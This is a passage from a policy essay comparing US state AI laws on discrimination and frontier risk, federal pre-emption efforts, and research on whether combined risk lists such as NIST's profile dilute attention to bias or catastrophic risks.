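The harms do not overlap. A biased hiring tool could cost women any amount in lost pay without injuring anyone or damaging any property, and a recipe for a pathogen is not a decision about a consumer. The companies overlap only a little, as four invented cases show:

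| Company | Discrimination laws | Frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| A Denver firm with 200 staff that buys a hiring tool | Colorado, as deployer | None |
| A start-up that builds the tool on another company's model | Colorado, as developer | None |
| A frontier developer whose chatbot's terms forbid use in such decisions | Probably none | California and New York |
| The same developer, when it uses the model to sort its own applicants in Denver and Chicago | Colorado and Illinois, as an employer | California and New York |

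The third row depends on an exclusion in Colorado's definition. A general chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets or configures it for decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and its usage policy prohibits that use. So the company that trained the model can have no duty in Colorado over a bias that reaches applicants through other companies' products.

### Texas puts several harms in one act

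Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. It has no threshold for size or computing power, so it applies to almost anyone who develops or uses AI in the state. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* bans AI systems that someone develops or deploys:

- in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime;
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group;
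- with the sole intent of infringing someone's constitutional rights;
- with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes.

It also bans government bodies from giving people social scores, and requires government agencies and health-care providers to disclose when they use AI with the public. Fines range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it could not, with more for each day a violation continues.

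The act's main bans require intent, which suits some harms much better than others. This requirement works for a person who builds a tool to make illegal images, but it works badly for bias, which usually comes from data rather than a wish to discriminate. The act adds that unequal results alone do not prove intent, so the tool with the three-point gap would probably be lawful in Texas and unlawful in Illinois. The requirement also works badly for loss of control, which nobody intends. A developer who carelessly let its model explain how to grow a pathogen would not breach the act unless the developer had aimed to encourage crime. The act does not require anyone to test for any of these harms.

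An early draft of the Texas bill had a category of high-risk systems, much like Colorado's first law. The final act does not.

The attorney general can demand information from a company after a consumer complains through his website, but the act defines a consumer as someone acting in a personal or household capacity, not an employment one. Under that definition, a rejected job applicant may have no way to start an investigation, though the ban on discrimination would still protect her.

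### Which laws reward companies for following NIST

NIST's lists are voluntary, but a legislature can encourage companies to use them by offering a legal defence in return. Colorado's 2024 law went furthest. It presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if its practices closely aligned with the AI RMF, according to Vote Smart's *SB 24-205*. It also offered a defence to companies that complied with a recognised framework and took steps to find and correct violations. A firm selling hiring software would have had a legal reason to work through the AI RMF, including the safety parts that have little to do with hiring.

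The replacement removed this protection, which had covered the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI (National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026)). Companies may still use a framework as evidence that they behaved sensibly, but Colorado courts don't have to accept it.

Texas is the only one of these states whose law names the Generative AI Profile. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including testing and feedback from another person. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of the profile or another recognised framework. The profile therefore has modest legal value, since a company that finds the problem by testing does not need it. The defence probably matters most to large organisations, where one team can discover a violation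 that another intended.

It is also unclear what substantial compliance with the profile would involve, because the profile is a long set of suggested actions with no pass mark. A lender might reasonably skip the actions about weapons, but the Texas act does not specify whether the lender would then keep its protection. Because the act refers to the latest version of the profile, any federal revision would also change the defence. If NIST removed the bias actions, a company could meet the condition for a defence against a discrimination claim without having done any of them.

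Neither California's SB 53 nor Illinois's employment law has a defence of this kind. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they build national and international standards, such as NIST's, into their frameworks, but it gives them no protection in court for following those standards.

### Why Colorado's law fared worse than California's

Frontier AI laws appear to have survived where discrimination laws have not. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's frontier law is about to take effect. Colorado delayed its discrimination law, was sued over it and then rewrote it.

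The record across states is mixed. Frontier laws were also weakened or blocked, mostly before anyone signed them. SB 1047 failed, and New York cut its fines by 90%. Illinois's employment law took effect on time. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 with safeguards for employment, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, had asked for a veto. California's rules on automated decisions, issued under its privacy law, take effect on the same day as Colorado's. A privacy specialist calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different" in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

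The number of companies affected probably explains why the two laws fared differently better than their subjects do. SB 53 applies to a handful of very large developers, some of which already published safety frameworks. Colorado's 2024 law would have imposed new programmes on employers, landlords and colleges across the state, many of which had never thought of themselves as AI companies. The requirements that have survived in both fields are mostly about disclosure, such as California's rule that developers publish a framework and Colorado's rule that employers send a letter.

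Lobbying in Colorado continued after the duties were reduced. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies have at least twelve months after the final rules, and complained that the state had published no estimate of the cost. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer and children's organisations asked for stronger rules. The state adopted its rules less than four weeks after the Chamber's letter and did not change the start date.

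### Federal attempts to override state laws

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried twice to attach it to unrelated legislation and failed both times. In the clearest defeat, on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. After these attempts failed, the administration acted without Congress.

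| Federal move | Discrimination laws | Frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Cites Colorado's law as an example of the problem | Open to challenge, like any state AI law |
| White House framework, March 2026 | States could not "unduly burden" AI use in activities that are lawful without AI | States could not regulate AI development |
| Justice Department joins xAI's suit, April 2026 | Attacks Colorado's duty to reduce discrimination | Not affected |
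| House discussion draft, June 2026 | States keep power over how people use AI | Frozen for three years, with federal duties on developers |
| Federal Trade Commission proposal, July 2026 | A law like Colorado's would yield where it conflicts with federal rules | Not the stated target |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | States keep their rules for companies and people that use AI | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports |

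The executive and legislative branches have mostly targeted different laws. The executive branch directed its legal challenges at Colorado's discrimination law and proposed no federal law against biased AI to replace it. The House bills would replace state frontier laws with similar federal duties. The June draft, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), required safety frameworks and an independent audit every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It used California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define a catastrophe. For a company worried about weapons risk, the draft would have been stricter than SB 53.

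The White House framework is the most mixed of these moves. It would leave general fraud and consumer protection laws in place, as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports. Rejecting women because they are women is unlawful with or without AI, so a state could presumably still prosecute that. A duty to explain an otherwise lawful rejection is easier to call a burden on AI use. In the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat says a federal law like this could remove parts of Texas's act and leave others standing. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the act in 2025, he wrote that if federal law came to prohibit state enforcement, his agencies should make sure Texas did not lose federal funding.

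None of the executive moves is a statute. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, has argued at each step that a president or an agency cannot cancel state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The technology industry wants Congress to do it instead. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax from faster AI adoption, but the estimate rests on CCIA's assumptions.

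After Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, proposed on 19 November turning its ban into a floor, so that federal law would override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the change. Under a floor, California and New York could keep any rule stricter than the federal one.

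Some state politicians would divide the work by type of risk. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel in December that Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states handle issues like children's safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Because Congress has not acted, he also plans to reintroduce a state bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, replied that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. His complaint is fair for the discrimination laws, which cover small businesses, but weak for frontier laws that start at $500 million in revenue.

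### What separation gains and loses

Separate laws can have clear triggers. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it has used, and an employer knows whether it uses software to choose whom to interview. Neither has to decide whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk, as a signatory of the EU code does. Reports under each law can also go to people who know the subject. Reports of a developer losing control of a model go to California's emergency-services office, and workers' complaints go to Illinois's human-rights agency.

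Separation also limits the damage from a lawsuit or a repeal. The court order in xAI's case covers Colorado's 2024 law and any replacement, so it also delays the notices and explanations that replaced the disputed duty. If Colorado had put its frontier rules in the same act, the order might have delayed those too, but it did not affect SB 53.

Separate laws can leave some harms uncovered. California's SB 53 doesn't cover bias, and Colorado's law applies to a developer only if it intended its product for decisions about people, so bias in a general-purpose model can fall outside both. The EU's two routes leave a similar gap. A specialised biology model trained with much less than 10^26 operations can also fall outside both state laws, because it is below SB 53's computing threshold and makes no decisions about consumers. An incident that killed 40 people would fall below SB 53's threshold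 for deaths, however badly the company had behaved.

A separate law also has only its own supporters to defend it. Legislators who care about weapons had no reason to defend Colorado's impact assessments, because the bill contained nothing they wanted. It is hard to know whether a shared bill would have saved the assessments. Texas's mixed act has lasted, but it requires so little of companies on either subject that few had much reason to fight it.

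## Do combined lists dilute attention or win it for neglected risks?

Separate laws left Colorado's impact assessments with few defenders. Putting bias, weapons and loss of control in one document may also have costs, which people were already debating before NIST published its profile. Four claims come up repeatedly, and more than one could be true.

### Four claims about a shared list

The dilution claim is that each added risk leaves less effort for the others. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) asks readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency, which protects workers from physical harm, also handling discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He thinks no single agency or profession can deal with every effect of AI. If he is right, a company that adds risks to its list without adding staff will test for the existing ones less thoroughly.

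People who work on present harms make a similar complaint about catastrophic risk. *AI Safety Summit*, a commentary from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, objected to the UK's emphasis on frontier risks because it affected "who gets attention, and consequently who gets power".

Another claim is that actions written to fit every risk turn into generic paperwork. *Beyond Bias and Compliance* (2023) argues that checklists suit narrow uses such as credit scoring but work less well when engineers need to change a system's behaviour quickly. If the claim is right, a company would have complete files on every risk but be no better at catching a biased hiring tool or a dangerous biology model.

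The case for including neglected risks is that an official list gives them legitimacy. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) drafted advice on catastrophic risk for NIST to put in the AI RMF. They pointed out that companies have reasons to follow voluntary guidance, because insurers or courts may expect them to show that they used it and governments sometimes make parts of it binding. If listing a risk does give it legitimacy, the risk should gain staff, tests and money afterward, while similar unlisted risks should not.

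The last claim is that opponents of one item can attack the whole document. Someone who attended a White House advisory committee's panel in March 2024 told Albergotti that "AI safety" might become synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI". Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told him it was absurd to put threats to civilisation in the same category as the diversity of generated pictures. If this claim is right, a campaign against one item will weaken or delay items that nobody opposed.

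Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, wants different names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair. He also guesses that some people who work on bias are broadening the word "safety" to undermine work on preventing extinction, but Albergotti quotes no evidence for this. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, says instead that academic researchers and trust-and-safety teams used the broad meaning first, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute tried to narrow it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends the broad meaning on philosophical grounds, arguing that work on bias and privacy is continuous with the field's traditional topics.

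### How a vague duty becomes paperwork

The most thorough research on the paperwork claim concerns civil-rights law in American workplaces. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Lauren Edelman analysed when 52 organisations changed their personnel practices. She found that the civil-rights mandates of the 1960s changed how employers ran their workplaces, because they made arbitrary treatment of workers look illegitimate and so encouraged employers to adopt due process.

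The changes did not necessarily reduce discrimination. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what it meant and whether they were complying. Edelman made this argument in a 1992 article, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*.

Dobbin (2018), in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, reviews her later book, *Working Law*, and describes what happened next:

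1. Personnel managers and consultants exaggerated the legal danger to persuade companies to adopt new procedures.
2. Company lawyers cited those procedures in court as evidence that the employer had not discriminated.
3. Judges began to mention the procedures, then to treat them as relevant.
4. In two decisions in 1998, the Supreme Court accepted grievance procedures as a defence in some harassment cases.

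Edelman calls this legal endogeneity: the organisations a law regulates end up shaping what the law requires. Dobbin writes that many of the procedures did little or nothing for equal opportunity and that some routinely backfired. He sees the same pattern in the response to the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Congress passed a law against fraud, companies proposed ethics codes, and consultants wrote "one-size-fits-all guidelines with no teeth".

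However, civil-rights law covers far fewer subjects than NIST's profile, so a long list cannot explain what Edelman found. The cause was a broad duty with no clear test of compliance. Her research is good evidence that companies will fill a vague AI framework with procedures that suit them, but not that adding weapons to a document about bias makes this worse.

The research also gives reason to worry about Texas's legal defence for companies that follow NIST's profile, because judges might learn what counts as compliance mainly from the companies they are judging.

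### When records replace judgement

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made an argument that fits long lists better. In a 2004 lecture to accountants, *The Risk Management of Everything*, he distinguished primary risks, such as a patient being harmed, from the secondary risk that an organisation will be blamed. He thought organisations were putting more and more effort into the secondary risk. Staff keep records to prove they followed the process, which distracts them from the primary risk.

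Power argues that the regulations are reasonable individually but harmful in combination. As categories of control multiply, organisations lose their sense of materiality, an accounting term for whether something is large enough to matter. A company that tracked how many of NIST's 212 actions it had documented might count a plan to halt a dangerous project the same as a record-keeping policy.

Power argued from examples, such as student references that had become too cautious to tell employers much, and did not measure how much time anyone lost. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), he used the financial crisis to argue that company-wide risk management had followed the "logic of the audit trail" instead of dealing with how risks connect.

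*Risk Management—the Revealing Hand* gives a more favourable picture. Its seven case studies show how a company's risk staff can get people to debate which risks matter most, and can help direct money to those risks. The cases don't show how often this happens. The debate was the useful part, and a combined list could give a fairness specialist and a biosecurity specialist a reason to have one.

### Are the AI lists generic?

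NIST's profile is less generic than the paperwork claim suggests. NIST tagged each action with about two risks on average, so most actions aren't meant to cover every risk, and its actions on bias include specific metrics. The claim fits the weapons entry better, since NIST specified no tests there.

Barrett and colleagues faced the same trade-off in drafting their guidance. They noted that tailoring it too closely to one industry might make it unusable in others. They also wanted each piece to be small, affordable, and compatible with businesses' existing risk systems. Guidance that meets these criteria is more likely to be adopted, but it will tend to consist of things that almost any company can do.

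The EU code is more specific about its mandatory risks. Companies' own safety frameworks mostly cover only a few catastrophic risks but still scored poorly in SaferAI's review, so short, specialised documents can also make weak promises.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) reports similar results for the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House. Researchers found widespread partial compliance, which the paper says is to be expected when outsiders have weak rights to audit. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) likewise attributes the risk of symbolic compliance to a lack of enforceable standards or independent oversight. Neither explanation depends on how many risks a document covers.

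Steps that apply to many risks can also be useful. In comments to NIST, CDT (2024) argued that AI risk management needs common concepts, approaches and infrastructure as a foundation. One incident-reporting system could take both a complaint that a hiring tool rejects women and a report that a chatbot explained how to culture a pathogen. Records of which model version is in use would help investigate both, and monitoring after release could detect both problems. Different people would still have to study the two reports.

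*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which draws on experience of auditing AI systems, claims that systems discriminate "because no process required fairness validation before deployment", not because bias is unsolvable. Auditors have an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible for a company that never ran a simple test with paired CVs. Providing a form is not enough, though, since many model cards on Hugging Face have blank risk sections.

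### Do warnings about extinction crowd out concern about bias?

The best-known evidence against the dilution claim comes from surveys of the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people:

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US |
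| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US |

Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about existential risk from AI, another's about its immediate harms and the third's about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

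Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. It did not reduce their belief that AI could cause immediate harms. That rating rose by 0.18 points in Study 1 and 0.12 in Study 3, although the Study 3 increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted their results.

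One result suggested distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after adjustment this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the larger Study 3, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which was not statistically significant. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

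A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, cites the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The experiments cannot show how a company would behave, because a participant could rate both risks 9 out of 10, while a company with four testers has to divide their time between weapons and bias. After reading about weapons, a manager might worry about bias just as much but still move a tester from bias to weapons. Participants also read briefly about one kind of risk at a time, whereas staff using a combined framework would see both for years.

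In Study 3, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely. Yet companies' safety frameworks mostly cover weapons and leave out discrimination. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction.

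*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It counts the experiments as evidence that talk of existential risk does not distract individuals, but leaves open whether such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

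*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes what a stronger argument that existential risk distracts from present harms would have to show. Talk of existential risk would have to increase investment in AI or let companies frame the public debate, and this would have to detract from work on present harms. The paper gives reasons to doubt these steps, one being that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands. But this is weak evidence about bias, since a developer told Reuel and colleagues that business customers associate bias with reputational damage less than they do toxic output.

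### Has effort on bias fallen as lists grew?

When NIST shortened its draft profile and added CBRN actions, the share of Govern and Map actions that address bias rose from 13% to 22%, so the weapons actions did not crowd bias out of the document. These percentages don't measure how much work companies do on each risk.

The EU drafters made discrimination optional while shortening their mandatory list, so a growing list cannot explain that change. Developers' reporting on bias fell in 2024, the year many of them promised to write safety frameworks. Catastrophic risk could have taken some of their attention, but most of those frameworks do not cover bias. Risks can compete for the same budget even when they are covered in separate documents.

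Under separate state laws for bias and weapons, small employers have no work to do on weapons. This could leave them more time to address bias, though nobody appears to have checked whether it does.

Frameworks commonly address dilution by setting a mandatory minimum list of risks. The EU code's list requires even sceptical signatories to assess loss of control. But a minimum list covers only the risks its drafters include, and the EU code's omits discrimination.

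Other proposals would reduce the load. GovAI, a research centre, asked NIST to keep burdens proportionate to a system's impact, which could excuse a small company from most of the work on weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down AI Safety* recommends broad discussions alongside specialised groups on particular risks. That would suit governments and large companies better than a firm with only one compliance officer, who would have to attend both.

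### Does a listed risk get money?

The clearest case is a European Commission tender, worth about €9 million, for technical help with assessing systemic risks. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) dates its opening to 2 May 2025. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists the tender's six parts. Four match the code's mandatory risks, and the other two cover "sociotechnical" risks and software for testing AI agents.

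A group led by the non-profit FAR.AI won the CBRN contract. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the group will spend three years modeling how attacks might happen, developing tests, and trying to get dangerous help from AI models.

The timing fits the legitimation claim, since the Commission opened the tender seven weeks after the third draft cut the mandatory list to these four risks. But the AI Office was responsible for both the drafting and the contracts, so the same priorities probably shaped both. CBRN was also far from neglected. Loss of control is a better test because companies' safeguards against it are much weaker, but its contract could equally reflect concern that predates the list.

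Discrimination has no contract of its own. It may fall under sociotechnical risks, which the consultancy Technopolis Group will study until the end of 2028, but the company's announcement, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), does not mention it. The announcement shows that a subject outside the four mandatory ones can still receive public money.

The American record is no clearer. Two months before NIST finished its profile, sixteen developers had promised to publish safety frameworks, so the profile cannot have prompted them to start working on weapons. Colorado's 2024 law, which rewarded companies for following the AI RMF, would have been a better test if it had taken effect. There appears to be no documented case of a neglected risk gaining staff, tests or money because an official list included it.

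### Can an attack on one entry sink the rest?

Albergotti's warning came true in part. Sixteen months after his article, the White House told NIST to remove diversity and two other subjects from the AI RMF. The profile's entries on weapons and bias both survived, so opponents of some subjects have not brought down the whole document.

The dispute may still have affected subjects that nobody attacked. NIST put off updating its Playbook until after the revision, so companies that want newer suggestions on safety have to wait too.

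Drafters can change the status of one risk in a combined list without changing the others. In the EU code, discrimination became optional while loss of control stayed mandatory. Barrett and colleagues had wanted each piece of their advice to NIST to be separable, so that the agency could reject one without spoiling the others. But separable entries are also easier for a later government to delete.

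State laws give mixed evidence. The lawsuit over Colorado's discrimination law did not extend to California's frontier law, as the shared-fate claim would predict for separate statutes. But Texas's act, which covers a mix of risks, has also survived.

### The comparison nobody has made

Researchers could directly test how combining risks in one document affects the work done on each. They could give some product teams at similar companies a single document on bias, weapons and loss of control, and give others separate documents with the same duties and total budget. For a year, they would record staff hours and tests for each risk. Outside testers could also plant known faults, such as a model that scores women's CVs lower, and see which teams found them.

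If teams with the combined document spent fewer hours on risks they already covered, that would support the dilution claim. If they spent as many hours but found fewer faults, generic paperwork would more likely be the problem. If they did more work on a risk they had ignored, that would support the legitimation claim, especially if teams with separate documents showed no such increase. The experiment could not test shared fate, which depends on politics and would require following many documents through changes of government.

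Companies are unlikely to agree to a randomised trial, but researchers could follow them over time, as Edelman did with her 52 organisations. If NIST's revision removes outcomes related to bias from the AI RMF, researchers could compare bias testing before and after the change at companies that rely on the framework and at companies that do not. They would need figures from before the change, but companies do not publish how many hours they spend on each risk.
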